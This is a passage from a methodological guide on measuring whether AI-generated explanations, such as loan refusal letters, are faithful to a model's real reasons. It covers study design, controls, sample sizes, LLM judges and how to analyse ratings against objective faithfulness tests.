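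Averaging the ratings of many applicants hardly helps to detect the bias. Rasel and colleagues cite earlier work in which people rated algorithms as fairer when the outcome favoured them, even when they knew that the algorithm was biased against some groups. The group with more refusals might therefore give slightly lower ratings. If approved applicants give an average rating of 4.4 and refused applicants 3.8, and the approval rates are 73% and 65% as in the name test, the averages are 4.24 for group A and 4.19 for group B. With a standard deviation of 1, the lender would need around 6,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, whereas the name test found the bias with 200 files.

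People can notice patterns when they see several decisions. In *Trust in Transparency*, Sunny (2025) had seven people each try a loan system ten times with different inputs. One reported that it accepted an income of 30,000 and rejected one of 25,000, which amounts to a small swap test. Real applicants can't usually apply ten times with different details. Even two friends with identical finances and names from different groups would get the same decision in 82% of cases, and chance could explain a difference.

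Applicants could judge the bias if the lender told them about it. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment with more than 160 people and found that exposing unfairness across a whole model may take a different style of explanation than exposing unfairness in a single case. A letter that mentions the effect of a different name could expose unfairness in a single case. To expose the overall pattern, the lender could print the approval rates from its name test, 73% and 65%, in every letter. Fairness ratings would probably fall, although the model would be no more biased than before.

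## Designing a study that collects both kinds of measure

In a single study, the lender can find out how people rate the model's letters, whether the letters are faithful, and whether they improve decisions. Suppose the lender recruits people to act as loan officers. Each person reads an application, the model's answer and a letter, accepts or rejects the answer, and rates the letter. Whether the results are meaningful depends largely on choices the lender makes before anyone takes part.

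### Choosing the task

The participants could decide the applications themselves or predict what the model will decide. Prediction is a proxy task, an easier task that stands in for the real one, and the simulatability tests described earlier rely on it. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tried both tasks with the same explanations.

The participants saw 24 pictures of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of each meal's nutrients. It explained its answers with either four pictures of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. In the other, 102 people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's answers and explanations to help.

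| | Similar pictures | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Judging the meal: trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Judging the meal: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Judging the meal: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's answers trusted and preferred the AI that showed similar pictures, while those who judged the meals trusted and preferred the one that listed ingredients. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that prediction forces people to study an explanation, whereas people making a decision can skip it. They did not test this cause, but they repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

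A lender that ran only the prediction task would not have learned which explanation helps people catch errors, because accuracy was the same with both. If it had run the real task but collected only ratings, it would have chosen the ingredient lists, even though people accepted 52% of the AI's wrong answers with the lists and 37% with similar pictures. Caution explains part of that gap, since people who saw the pictures also accepted slightly fewer correct answers. But they were also better at telling correct answers from wrong ones: sensitivity (d′) works out at 1.10 with the pictures and 0.83 with the lists.

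Even asking people to think aloud may change the result. Eleven more people judged the meals while describing their thoughts, and eight of them preferred the similar pictures, as people in the prediction task did. The lender should therefore interview officers in a separate session.

The task should also match what officers can check. Palod and colleagues point out that people who can solve a problem themselves don't need the explanation, so researchers learn little from comparing explanations in that case. A real officer can compare the debts with the bank statements but can't see the effect of the postcode. Participants should get exactly the documents that real officers get. The kind of reasoning also matters. Cohen and colleagues found that explanations helped with verbal logic but did not clearly help with visual puzzles.

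### Changing faithfulness and nothing else

To find out whether people respond to faithfulness, the lender needs faithful and unfaithful letters that are otherwise alike. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) describes a similar comparison using highlighted words. After exclusions, 286 participants decided whether tweets were offensive, with help from a classifier that was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. The faithful version highlighted the four words that most influenced the classifier, and the unfaithful version highlighted four random words.

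They also checked that the two versions differed in faithfulness. When they gave the classifier only the highlighted words, it repeated its original answer at least 97% of the time with the faithful words and 72% to 77% of the time with the random ones. Without such a check, a study may compare two versions that are equally unfaithful.

With the 76% classifier, trust averaged 2.6 with faithful highlights, 2.2 with random highlights and 2.6 with none. With the other two classifiers, faithfulness made no clear difference to the ratings. But random highlights also look implausible, so people may have disliked them for that reason rather than for being unfaithful. Papenmeier and colleagues leave open whether people would accept highlights that look sensible but are unfaithful, which is what the lender most needs to know.

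The lender can separate the two by swapping letters between files. Every applicant in the study has both debts and a short employment history. The lender first uses concept edits to find some applications that the model refused because of the debts and others that it refused because of the short employment history.

| | Letter blames debts | Letter blames employment history |
|---|---|---|
| Model refused because of debts | Faithful | Unfaithful |
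| Model refused because of employment history | Unfaithful | Faithful |

Each letter is faithful for half the files and unfaithful for the other half, so its wording can't explain a difference between faithful and unfaithful letters. The facts it states are true of every file, and only its claim about the cause is sometimes false. If people rate the faithful and unfaithful letters equally, they probably can't detect this kind of unfaithfulness. Participants should be recruits who know the files come from a study, and the lender should tell them afterwards that some letters were misleading.

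Length needs the same care. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), a model revised its explanations over several rounds. They grew longer, and fewer of them failed the faithfulness test. The revisions may have made them more faithful, or the longer explanations may just have mentioned more of what the test checks for. The sample explanations in a prompt can have a similar effect. Siegel and colleagues found that models mentioned fewer factors when they imitated short human-written examples than when they imitated long ones.

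The lender should set one word limit for all letters and ask a few people who are not otherwise in the study to rate how clear each letter is. It can then replace any pair in which one letter is clearly easier to read.

### Control conditions

High ratings mean little without something to compare them with. The lender can use each control to answer a different question, and learns most by comparing neighbouring rows of this table.

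| What participants get | What the comparison with the row above shows |
|---|---|
| The file alone | Starting point |
| The file and the model's answer | The effect of the answer |
| The answer and an empty letter | The effect of having any text at all |
| The answer and a letter by another model | The effect of sensible reasons |
| The answer and the model's own letter | What the model adds about itself |

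Buçinca and colleagues included the first two rows. People judged 46% of meals correctly on their own, 68% with the AI's answers, and 74% with answers and explanations. If the researchers had compared only the first and last groups, they might have credited the explanations with a 28-point improvement, even though 22 of those points came with the answers alone.

An empty letter repeats the decision as if it were a reason, for example "We refused this application because it did not meet our requirements for approval." Researchers call such explanations placebic, after the placebo. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used them in a study of chess puzzles, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*. When participants chose a wrong move in practice, one group read empty explanations such as "This move is the most advantageous." Another read useful ones such as "This forks the king and rook with your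 pawn." The two groups were about equally satisfied, although only the useful explanations taught them anything about chess. A study with only a no-explanation control would have found that explanations increase satisfaction, and might have attributed the increase to their content.

*Features of Explainability* (2022) reports a similar result. Its control group read mere descriptions and scored 25.86 on the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which was not significantly different from the scores of two groups that got real explanations. But empty explanations don't always work this well. Shymanski and colleagues mention one earlier study in which empty explanations increased trust only if people thought a human had written them, and another in which such explanations made people agree with an AI more often. The lender therefore has to measure the effect of an empty letter in its own setting.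 That letter should be as long as the others, or the comparison will mix the effects of length and content.

Another control is a letter from a different model that saw only the file and the verdict. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations from other models provided most of the gain in predicting a model's answers. If officers decide as well with this letter as with one from the lender's own model, the benefit comes from sensible arguments about loans. Without this control, the lender could mistake that benefit for insight into its own model.

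### Fixing the model's accuracy and planting errors

A study that tests a very accurate model gives participants few chances to follow a wrong prediction. Papenmeier and colleagues counted how often people gave up a correct judgement to follow a classifier's wrong one. Their 97% accurate classifier gave each person only one chance to do this, and each condition had only about 32 people. People followed the wrong prediction 36% of the time with faithful highlights and 6% of the time without highlights, although they reported more trust without highlights. This apparent conflict between behaviour and ratings comes from few observations, and Papenmeier and colleagues call the results of this measure ambiguous.

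Buçinca and colleagues made their AI wrong 25% of the time. They varied the meals but placed the errors at questions 4, 7, 11, 16, 22 and 23 for everyone. Keeping the positions fixed matters because an early error can make people suspicious of every later answer. Palod and colleagues used both shared and random problems. The shared problems ruled out difficulty as an explanation for differences between groups, and the random ones kept the results from depending on a small hand-picked set.

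The lender should know exactly what is wrong in each file. For example, the model may have counted a yearly insurance payment as a monthly debt. The lender can then ask participants who reject the answer to say why, and separate those who found the error from those who guessed. Invented errors may be unusually easy to spot, so real mistakes that the lender has traced to their source are better, if it has enough of them.

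Half of the correct answers and half of the wrong answers should come with faithful letters, and the rest with unfaithful ones. If most unfaithful letters accompanied wrong answers, participants might seem to detect unfaithfulness when they had only noticed that the answer was wrong.

### Comparing letters within or between people

Each participant could see every kind of letter or only one kind. Showing every kind allows a within-person comparison, which helps because people judge by different standards. In the headline study by Sharma and colleagues, some people cited the lack of an explanation as a reason to trust a response, and others as a reason to distrust it.

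The drawback is that reading one letter can change how people read the next. A participant who has read that a postcode led to a refusal will look for postcodes in every later file. Comparisons can also reveal differences people would otherwise miss, as happened when Sharma's participants ranked responses they had rated almost equally.

Because loan officers read many letters, the lender can mix correct and wrong answers, and faithful and unfaithful letters, in each officer's set of files. It should assign the control conditions to separate groups. Each applicant should see and rate only one letter, since applicants normally receive just one.

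### Paying participants and registering the analysis

Study participants lose nothing by approving a bad loan, so they may accept or reject everything without reading. A bonus for correct judgements, like the one Palod and colleagues paid, gives them a reason to read carefully. But a poorly designed bonus can discourage effort. In the pilot of their chess study, Shymanski and colleagues paid for each test puzzle solved without errors, and people stopped trying once they had made a mistake. The researchers then switched to deducting 20% of the puzzle's bonus for each mistake.

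If accepting a wrong answer costs the lender more than rejecting a correct one, the bonus can reflect that difference. Such a bonus will make people more cautious, so it has to be the same in every group.

Before collecting data, the lender should also register its analysis by publishing its main question, main measure, number of participants, exclusion rules and statistical tests. Otherwise it can choose whichever result looks best. If a study runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects exist, the chance of at least one significant result is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). A study with five groups and several rating scales can easily reach 20 tests. Papenmeier and colleagues divided their significance threshold by nine, but their nine conditions form 36 possible pairs.

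Researchers have similar leeway in choosing which participants to exclude. Buçinca and colleagues dropped 17 of 200 people from one experiment and 11 of 113 from the other for failing questions such as "What color is the sky?" Papenmeier and colleagues dropped 41 of 327 for failed attention checks or incomplete answers. Researchers who decide whom to drop after seeing the results can unintentionally change those results.

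### How many people the study needs

Suppose people accept 50% of the model's wrong answers with the current letter. The lender wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40% with a new letter, using the usual 5% significance level. If every judgement came from a different person, each group would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 385 judgements.

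The normal distribution gives 1.96 for the 5% level and 0.84 for the 80% chance. Only judgements of wrong answers count towards the 385.

It is tempting to have 97 people judge four wrong answers each. But some people accept almost everything and others almost nothing, so a person's second judgement partly repeats the first. The intraclass correlation ρ measures this. It is 0 if judgements by the same person are no more alike than judgements by different people, and 1 if each person always does the same thing. The number of independent judgements that m judgements by one person are worth is

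m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.2, four judgements are worth 4/1.6 = 2.5.

| Wrong answers per person | Worth in independent judgements | People per group | Judgements per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 385 | 385 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 154 | 616 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 108 | 1,080 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 93 | 1,860 |

Giving each person more files soon adds little. With ρ = 0.2, one person's judgements are never worth more than 1/ρ = 5 independent ones, however many wrong answers that person judges, so each group needs at least 77 people. The number of people needed depends heavily on ρ, which a pilot can roughly estimate. With four wrong answers per person, each group would need 111 people if ρ were 0.05 and 212 if it were 0.4.

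The study with 97 people per group would have about a 60% chance of detecting the difference, not 80%. If the lender also analysed the judgements as if they were independent, it would find a significant difference about 12% of the time when none existed.

If ρ was 0.2 in the study by Palod and colleagues, the 100 judgements of wrong answers in each group gave as much information as about 62 independent judgements. Groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of around 25 percentage points or more. The largest difference the study found between groups in how often people accepted wrong answers was 11 points.

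Comparing four new letters with the current one, at a stricter significance level of 0.05/4 for each comparison, raises the requirement from 154 to 219 people per group. If the lender expects to exclude 10% of participants, it must recruit 172 per group to keep 154. A within-person comparison, in which everyone judges two wrong answers with each of two letters, would need 154 people in total instead of 308, provided that reading one letter didn't affect judgements of the other.

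Judgements of the same file also resemble each other. If everyone saw the same four errors, the result might hold only for those errors, and recruiting more people wouldn't help. The lender could prepare 40 files with errors and give each participant four of them.

### Language models in place of human raters

A study of this size is expensive, but a language model can rate thousands of explanations in a day. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations of predictions made by several kinds of machine-learning model. GPT-5.4 played roles such as manager or end user and rated eight qualities from 1 to 7, producing 17,252 sets of ratings.

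To validate the model's ratings, the researchers asked 48 people to rate explanations of one case from a dataset of telephone customers who might leave their provider. For each of four text explanations, they averaged the ratings on each of the eight qualities, which gave 32 pairs of human and model averages. The rank correlation between the human and model averages was 0.693.

This correlation mixes agreement about which qualities score higher with agreement about which explanations are better. Across all text explanations, the model gave an average of 5.70 for clarity and 2.89 for actionability (how much an explanation helps someone decide what to do). If people also find explanations clearer than they are actionable, the correlation will be high even if the model can't tell a good explanation from a bad one. For any single quality, there were only four explanations to compare, and the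 correlations ranged from −0.894 for actionability to 1.000 for simplicity and transparency. Two random orderings of four items match perfectly one time in 24, so these correlations are weak evidence, and Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call them exploratory.

They also compared the model's faithfulness ratings with technical measures, using explanations from LIME and from SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from each feature. One measure is how much the prediction changes when features are removed in the order of importance given by the explanation. Its correlation with the faithfulness ratings was −0.127. Three measures of stability, or how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, had correlations of 0.664 to 0.749.

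A stable explanation can still be unfaithful. For example, a letter that always cites debts is perfectly stable, even when debts weren't the reason. The researchers add that SHAP was generally both more stable and more highly rated than LIME, which could account for part of the correlation. The instructions to the judge, GPT-5.4, also named the method behind each explanation, and the method accounted for about 87% of the variation in the faithfulness ratings. GPT-5.4 had no access to the models being explained, so it may have largely rated the methods by their reputations.

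Training language models on human ratings can improve their agreement with those ratings. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Domnich, Välja and colleagues, 2025) introduced the CounterEval dataset, in which 206 people rated 30 explanations of what someone would have to change to get a different outcome. After excluding ten people, the researchers sorted the average ratings into low, medium and high and had language models predict the category. GPT-4 predicted the correct category up to 63% of the time without training on the data, and the best of the models trained on it reached 85%.

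The 85% comes from a test in which the models had already seen the same explanations rated on other qualities. Most of the qualities were correlated, so a model could infer a trust rating from a satisfaction rating. When the test used six new explanations, the best score was 81%. For trust, Llama 3 70B scored 50% both with and without training. The researchers also trained models to imitate four individual participants, with accuracies from 66% to 90%, so a model that imitates the average person may predict a particular person's ratings poorly.

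Models can also stand in for people who use explanations rather than rate them. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) collected 2,730 judgements from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 about forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. The same two models had written explanations of the forecasts, using a method that had scored highly for quality in earlier work, and then did several tasks as readers.

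| Task | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast changes with new inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise forecasts from corrupted data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

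Only the last difference was significant. For the others, the data are compatible with moderate gains or losses, so they don't prove that explanations are useless. In the first task, for example, the explanation could have multiplied the odds of a correct answer by anything from 0.47 to 1.48.

The second experiment also included an explanation written for a different week. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without an explanation, 3.95 with the matching explanation and 3.90 with the one from a different week. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raises confidence regardless of its content. The results suggest this, but the increase with the mismatched explanation just missed significance (p = 0.051). The lack of a significant difference between the two explanations (p = 0.12) doesn't show that content is irrelevant.

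The last task is the most worrying for a lender. The explanations made readers more willing to call any forecast reliable, but hardly changed their ability to tell good forecasts from bad ones. Readers called 95.0% of the normal forecasts reliable without an explanation and 98.3% with one. Response bias moved from −1.08 to −1.58, while sensitivity (d′) went from 1.12 to 1.08.

No people took part in these experiments, so the results may not apply to human readers. In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation* (2025), GPT-4o rated some types of explanation as more useful than others, much as people did. But the type of explanation significantly affected only people's accuracy on a task, not GPT-4o's. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared language models with a legal expert on 30 documents from human rights cases. Agreement was often fair by the usual standard,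 but with such a small sample, the confidence intervals were too wide for this result to be reliable.

### Why agreement with people cannot validate a judge of faithfulness

If the lender wants to know how clear people will find a letter, human ratings are the right standard for a model judge, because they measure clarity to readers. They aren't the right standard for faithfulness, because the raters haven't tested the model and can only report whether a letter's reasons seem likely. A judge that agreed with them perfectly would repeat their mistakes and rate the debt letter above the true letter about the postcode.

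One of the recommenders in *How Prompting Shapes LLM-Generated Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Oshchepkov and Tommasel, 2026) ignored the user's tastes and suggested whatever was most popular. A fixed template stated this truthfully, while language models that knew the user's history wrote explanations that connected the item to the user's tastes. GPT-4.1-mini was given the user's profile, the item and the explanation, and rated how well each explanation conveyed the reasoning behind the recommendation. It gave the truthful template 1.01 out of 5 for music and 1.92 for films, while the personalised explanations averaged 3.40 to 3.71. People might well have given similar ratings, which would have made GPT-4.1-mini look like a well-validated judge.

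The correlation of 0.693 from *XAI-Arena* shows how little agreement can settle. Suppose a judge's ratings have this correlation with people's ratings, and people's ratings have no correlation with measured faithfulness. The judge's own correlation with faithfulness could then be anything from −0.72 to +0.72. If people's ratings had a correlation of 0.5 with faithfulness, the range would still run from −0.28 to 0.97. (These limits apply to ordinary correlations, but rank correlations have the same problem.)

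To validate a judge of faithfulness, the lender needs letters whose faithfulness it has measured by changing the model's inputs. The swapped letters about debts and employment history would work well. A judge that sees only the file and the letter would probably do little better than guessing, because both letters give true facts and sensible reasons. The lender could also give the judge the measured effects, but then the judge would only have to check whether the letter names the items that mattered. People can do this narrower task too, so comparing the judge's answers with theirs is a fair test of how well it does it.

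## Analysing ratings and objective measures together

When the study ends, the lender has ratings and a faithfulness score for each letter, and a record of which answers people accepted. Before correlating the ratings with the objective scores, the lender has to decide what counts as one data point, because the result depends heavily on that choice.

### Letters, participants and methods

The lender could compare individual letters, participants, or methods of writing letters. Suppose three methods each explain four refusals, and each of the 12 letters is for a different applicant. Each cell shows a letter's average transparency rating (1 to 5), followed by its measured faithfulness (0 to 1).

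| Method | First letter | Second letter | Third letter | Fourth letter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 / 0.6 | 3.5 / 0.2 | 2.5 / 0.6 | 2.5 / 0.2 | 3.0 / 0.4 |
| B | 4.0 / 0.7 | 4.0 / 0.3 | 3.0 / 0.7 | 3.0 / 0.3 | 3.5 / 0.5 |
| C | 4.5 / 0.8 | 4.5 / 0.4 | 3.5 / 0.8 | 3.5 / 0.4 | 4.0 / 0.6 |

The methods rank the same way on both measures, and the correlation between their averages is 1.00. Within each method, the correlation is 0 because a letter with a high rating is as likely to be unfaithful as one with a low rating. Pooling all 12 letters gives a correlation of 0.24. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The correlation between averages could help a designer choose a method, but an officer who finds one of method C's letters very transparent still can't tell whether its faithfulness is 0.8 or 0.4.

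Researchers who check automatic scores for text against human ratings have the same problem. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gives formulas for two of the levels. If m methods each explain the same n files, X holds the ratings and Y the objective scores, then

sample-level correlation = (1/n) × Σ C(Xᵢ, Yᵢ)

system-level correlation = C(X̄, Ȳ)

Here C is any correlation coefficient, Xᵢ and Yᵢ are the scores of the m explanations of file i, and X̄ and Ȳ are each method's averages over all files. The first formula compares explanations of the same file, which removes the effect of some files being harder to explain than others. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025) describes a third version, which pools all the scores regardless of which method wrote each explanation.

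The review *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) finds that automatic scores agree with people better on whole systems than on single sentences, and that the two levels can lead to different conclusions. But few studies compare many systems, and with only three, two unrelated measures will produce the same ranking by chance one time in six. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) describes a competition to rewrite medical abstracts in plain language. There were too few systems to see any pattern, and ratings of single sentences could only be −1, 0 or 1, so the organisers averaged the ratings for each abstract as a compromise.

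The lender can compare participants to check whether officers who feel better informed also make better decisions. Shymanski and colleagues did this by correlating people's helpfulness ratings with their test errors. This comparison works only for scores that differ between people, such as comprehension, prediction or reliance. If everyone reads the same letters, faithfulness is the same for every participant and can't be correlated with their ratings.

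### One model for people and letters

A mixed-effects model can keep these levels apart in a single analysis. It combines fixed effects, which are the relationships the lender wants to estimate, with random effects, which allow for the fact that people and letters differ. For participant i reading letter j by method m, a simple version is

ratingᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁F̄ₘ + β₂(Fⱼ − F̄ₘ) + uᵢ + wⱼ + eᵢⱼ

- Fⱼ is the letter's measured faithfulness and F̄ₘ is the average for its method.
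- β₁ is how much ratings rise from less faithful methods to more faithful ones.
- β₂ is how much they rise from less faithful letters to more faithful ones by the same method.
- uᵢ is how generously this participant rates letters in general.
- wⱼ is how much people like this letter for reasons other than its faithfulness.
- eᵢⱼ is whatever remains.

In the table above, β₁ is 5, since ratings rise by half a point for every 0.1 increase in faithfulness between methods, and β₂ is 0. Because there are only three methods, the lender should treat β₁ as a description of those methods and pay more attention to β₂.

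Researchers often include the participant term but omit the letter term, which can make a result look far too certain. Suppose 20 faithful and 20 unfaithful letters each get 50 ratings. The letters' general appeal varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and individual ratings vary around each letter's appeal with a standard deviation of 1. If an analysis treats all 2,000 ratings as independent, it gives the difference between faithful and unfaithful letters a standard error of 0.05. The correct standard error is 0.16, about three times as large, and recruiting more readers would hardly reduce it with only 40 letters.

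If participants read several letters about the same file, the model needs a term for the file. Another term can let β₂ vary between participants, since some people may notice unfaithfulness when others don't. The lender should also include the letter's length and whether the language model's answer was correct, unless the design already balances them. For accept-or-reject decisions, the same terms go into a logistic model, which predicts the odds that a participant accepts the answer.

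### Correcting a correlation for noise

Random error in either score pulls a correlation towards zero, so a weak correlation could mean that two qualities are unrelated or that the researchers measured them badly. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, explain this with classical test theory, which treats every observed score as a true score plus random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from the true scores. The observed correlation between two measures can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Dividing by that limit gives an estimate of what the correlation would be without the noise:

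corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Chen and colleagues found an average correlation of +0.012 between plausibility and simulation precision. The correlation of 0.388 between different raters' plausibility scores can serve as the reliability of plausibility. They give no such figure for precision, so suppose it is 0.20:

0.012 / √(0.388 × 0.20) = 0.012 / 0.279 = 0.043

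Because of noise, even a perfect relationship would have produced a correlation of only about 0.28. The observed correlation is far below that, and correcting it for noise gives about 0.04.

The reliability of 0.20 is a guess. With about six usable follow-up questions per explanation and a true precision of 80%, chance alone gives the measured precision a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 6), or 16 percentage points. A reliability of 0.20 then means that true precision varies between explanations with a standard deviation of about 8 points. If true precision varies less than this, the reliability is lower, but even a reliability of 0.05 would give a corrected correlation of only 0.09.

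The correction also rests on several assumptions:

- **The errors in the two scores are unrelated.** This fails if, for example, an ambiguous sentence makes readers misjudge both how plausible an explanation is and what it implies.
- **The reliabilities describe the scores in the correlation.** If each plausibility score was an average over three raters, its reliability would be about 0.66 and the corrected correlation 0.03. The observed correlation also compares only explanations of the same question. If these differ less than explanations in general, both reliabilities may be lower.
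- **The errors are random.** The correction can't help if a faithfulness test always misses the effect of postcodes.

The correction also widens the confidence interval, because with these reliabilities it multiplies both the correlation and the interval's limits by about 3.6. If the observed correlation had an interval of 0.05 on either side, the corrected interval would run from −0.14 to 0.22. A corrected value of 0.04 is therefore a best estimate under stated assumptions and doesn't prove that the true correlation is tiny.

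The lender can estimate the reliability of its faithfulness scores by measuring each letter twice, with separate runs of the model, and correlating the two sets of scores. Collecting more data on each letter is better than correcting for low reliability afterwards. If six follow-ups give a reliability of 0.20, 24 similar ones would give 0.50.

### Does a rating measure what its name suggests?

A multitrait-multimethod matrix is a table of correlations that shows whether scores correlate because they measure the same quality or because they come from the same method. It requires at least two qualities, each measured with at least two methods. The lender could try to measure understanding and faithfulness, each with a questionnaire and a test. These results are invented, and the brackets contain each measure's reliability.

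| | Understanding, rated | Understanding, tested | Faithfulness, rated | Faithfulness, tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Understanding, rated** | (0.85) | | | |
| **Understanding, tested** | 0.40 | (0.70) | | |
| **Faithfulness, rated** | 0.75 | 0.30 | (0.80) | |
| **Faithfulness, tested** | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | (0.75) |

Earlier sections call the rated version of faithfulness "perceived transparency". The tested versions are comprehension questions and concept edits. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes what to look for in such a table, which comes down to three questions.

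1. Do two measures of the same quality agree? For understanding they do to some extent (0.40), but for faithfulness they don't (0.04).
2. Do they agree more than measures of different qualities? They don't here, because the highest correlation is between the two ratings (0.75).
3. Do measures that share a method agree more than they should? The two ratings appear to. After correction for noise, their correlation is 0.75 / √(0.85 × 0.80), or 0.91, so applicants are giving nearly the same answer twice.

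The lender therefore can't use the rating in place of the faithfulness test. All four measures are fairly reliable, so low reliability isn't the reason.

Real data can show this pattern too. Xiao and colleagues analysed three experts' ratings of summaries from 17 models. Ratings of coherence correlated at 0.69 to 0.81 between experts. But each expert's ratings of coherence and relevance, which are meant to be different qualities, also correlated at 0.65 to 0.71. The experts may have been rating much the same quality in both cases.

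Objective tests also have this problem. Desai and colleagues compared how 53 models rank on 56 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule. Some benchmarks with the same format correlated more strongly than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. Accuracy on BBQ, the social bias dataset from earlier sections, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

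The lender should therefore use two tests of faithfulness if it can. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, kept only the 20% of words that an explanation ranked as most important, and checked whether these preserved a model's prediction better than random sets of the same size. One version of the test deleted the remaining words, and another replaced them with words from other texts. For one Llama model, the explanation's words beat the random ones 86.4% of the time with deletion but only 42.6% of the time with replacement. Of 28 combinations of model and task, 5 met the paper's threshold for positive evidence under one test but not the other. If two objective tests give such different results, a weak correlation between ratings and one of them is hard to interpret.

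### When a high rating carries no information

Correlations can be hard to picture, so the lender should also count the letters in each category. Suppose it has 200 letters. It calls a letter "transparent" if its average rating is at least 4 out of 5 and "opaque" otherwise, and it uses concept edits to classify each letter as faithful or unfaithful.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Total | Share unfaithful |
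|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rated transparent** | 90 | 60 | 150 | 40% |
| **Rated opaque** | 30 | 20 | 50 | 40% |
| **Total** | 120 | 80 | 200 | 40% |

A letter is unfaithful 40% of the time whatever its rating, so knowing the rating doesn't help an evaluator guess which letters are faithful.

The lender could also mislead people by reporting some figures from the same table alone. Readers rated 75% of the faithful letters (90 of 120) and 75% of the unfaithful letters as transparent, so reporting only the second figure would wrongly suggest that the unfaithful letters were especially deceptive. Ratings and tests agreed on 110 of the 200 letters, or 55%. Unrelated measures with these totals would also be expected to agree 55% of the time (0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40), so it would be misleading to present this result as slightly better than a coin toss.

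The two rates are only estimates. The standard error of their difference is √(0.24/150 + 0.24/50), or 8 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −16 to +16 points. The lender can rule out that the rating is very informative, but not that it is slightly informative. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 50 letters in the opaque group.

### Why one overall score hides the problem

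The lender's managers may prefer a single number. They could average the share of letters that readers rate transparent and the share that are faithful. The 200 letters would then score 0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 60% = 67.5%. Other sets of 200 letters could get the same score.

| Pattern | Unfaithful among 150 rated transparent | Unfaithful among 50 rated opaque | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings carry no information | 60 (40%) | 20 (40%) | 67.5% |
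| Ratings expose unfaithful letters | 30 (20%) | 50 (100%) | 67.5% |
| Ratings favour unfaithful letters | 80 (53%) | 0 (0%) | 67.5% |

If the lender discarded every opaque letter, it would remove most of the unfaithful letters in the second row but only faithful ones in the third. The overall score is the same because it depends on how many letters pass each check, not on which letters pass both. Changing the weights changes all three scores by the same amount.

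A weighted score also lets a strength on one measure make up for a weakness on the other. If friendlier wording raised the share of letters rated transparent from 75% to 95%, the score would rise to 77.5% without any letter becoming more faithful. Wording is usually easier to improve than faithfulness, so people who have to raise the score will probably work on the wording.

The choice of weights can also decide which method scores higher, and the data can't determine which weights are right. Suppose 90% of one method's letters seem transparent and 50% are faithful, while 60% of another's seem transparent and 75% are faithful. With equal weights, the first method scores 70% and the second 67.5%. If faithfulness counts for 60% of the score, the first scores 66% and the second 69%.

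The lender can choose between methods without a single score by setting a minimum for each measure, then comparing the methods that meet every minimum on the measure that matters most for the decision. This answers the best argument for a single score, which is that someone has to choose. Like a single score, it requires a judgement about what matters, but the judgement is visible, and the minimums prevent a friendly tone from making up for a false reason.

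### A study with 9,600 ratings and the wrong ground truth

All of this analysis is wasted if the objective score doesn't measure faithfulness. A master's thesis by Aziz (2026), *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, shows how that can happen. Eight people rated the output of a hate speech classifier based on BERT, an older language model. They judged 100 posts under four conditions:

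- BERT's classification alone
- an explanation by a GPT model working on its own
- a GPT explanation written with BERT's label
- a GPT explanation written with BERT's label and SHAP scores for how much each word mattered

Participants rated plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness from 1 to 5, giving 8 × 100 × 4 × 3 = 9,600 ratings. Correlations between rated faithfulness and "ground-truth" faithfulness were below 0.03. Aziz concludes that participants could not reliably tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

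The ground truth came from HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 social media posts (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020). Annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. For hateful and offensive posts, they also highlighted the words that justified the label, about five or six per post. These highlights record people's reasons for the label and contain no information about BERT.

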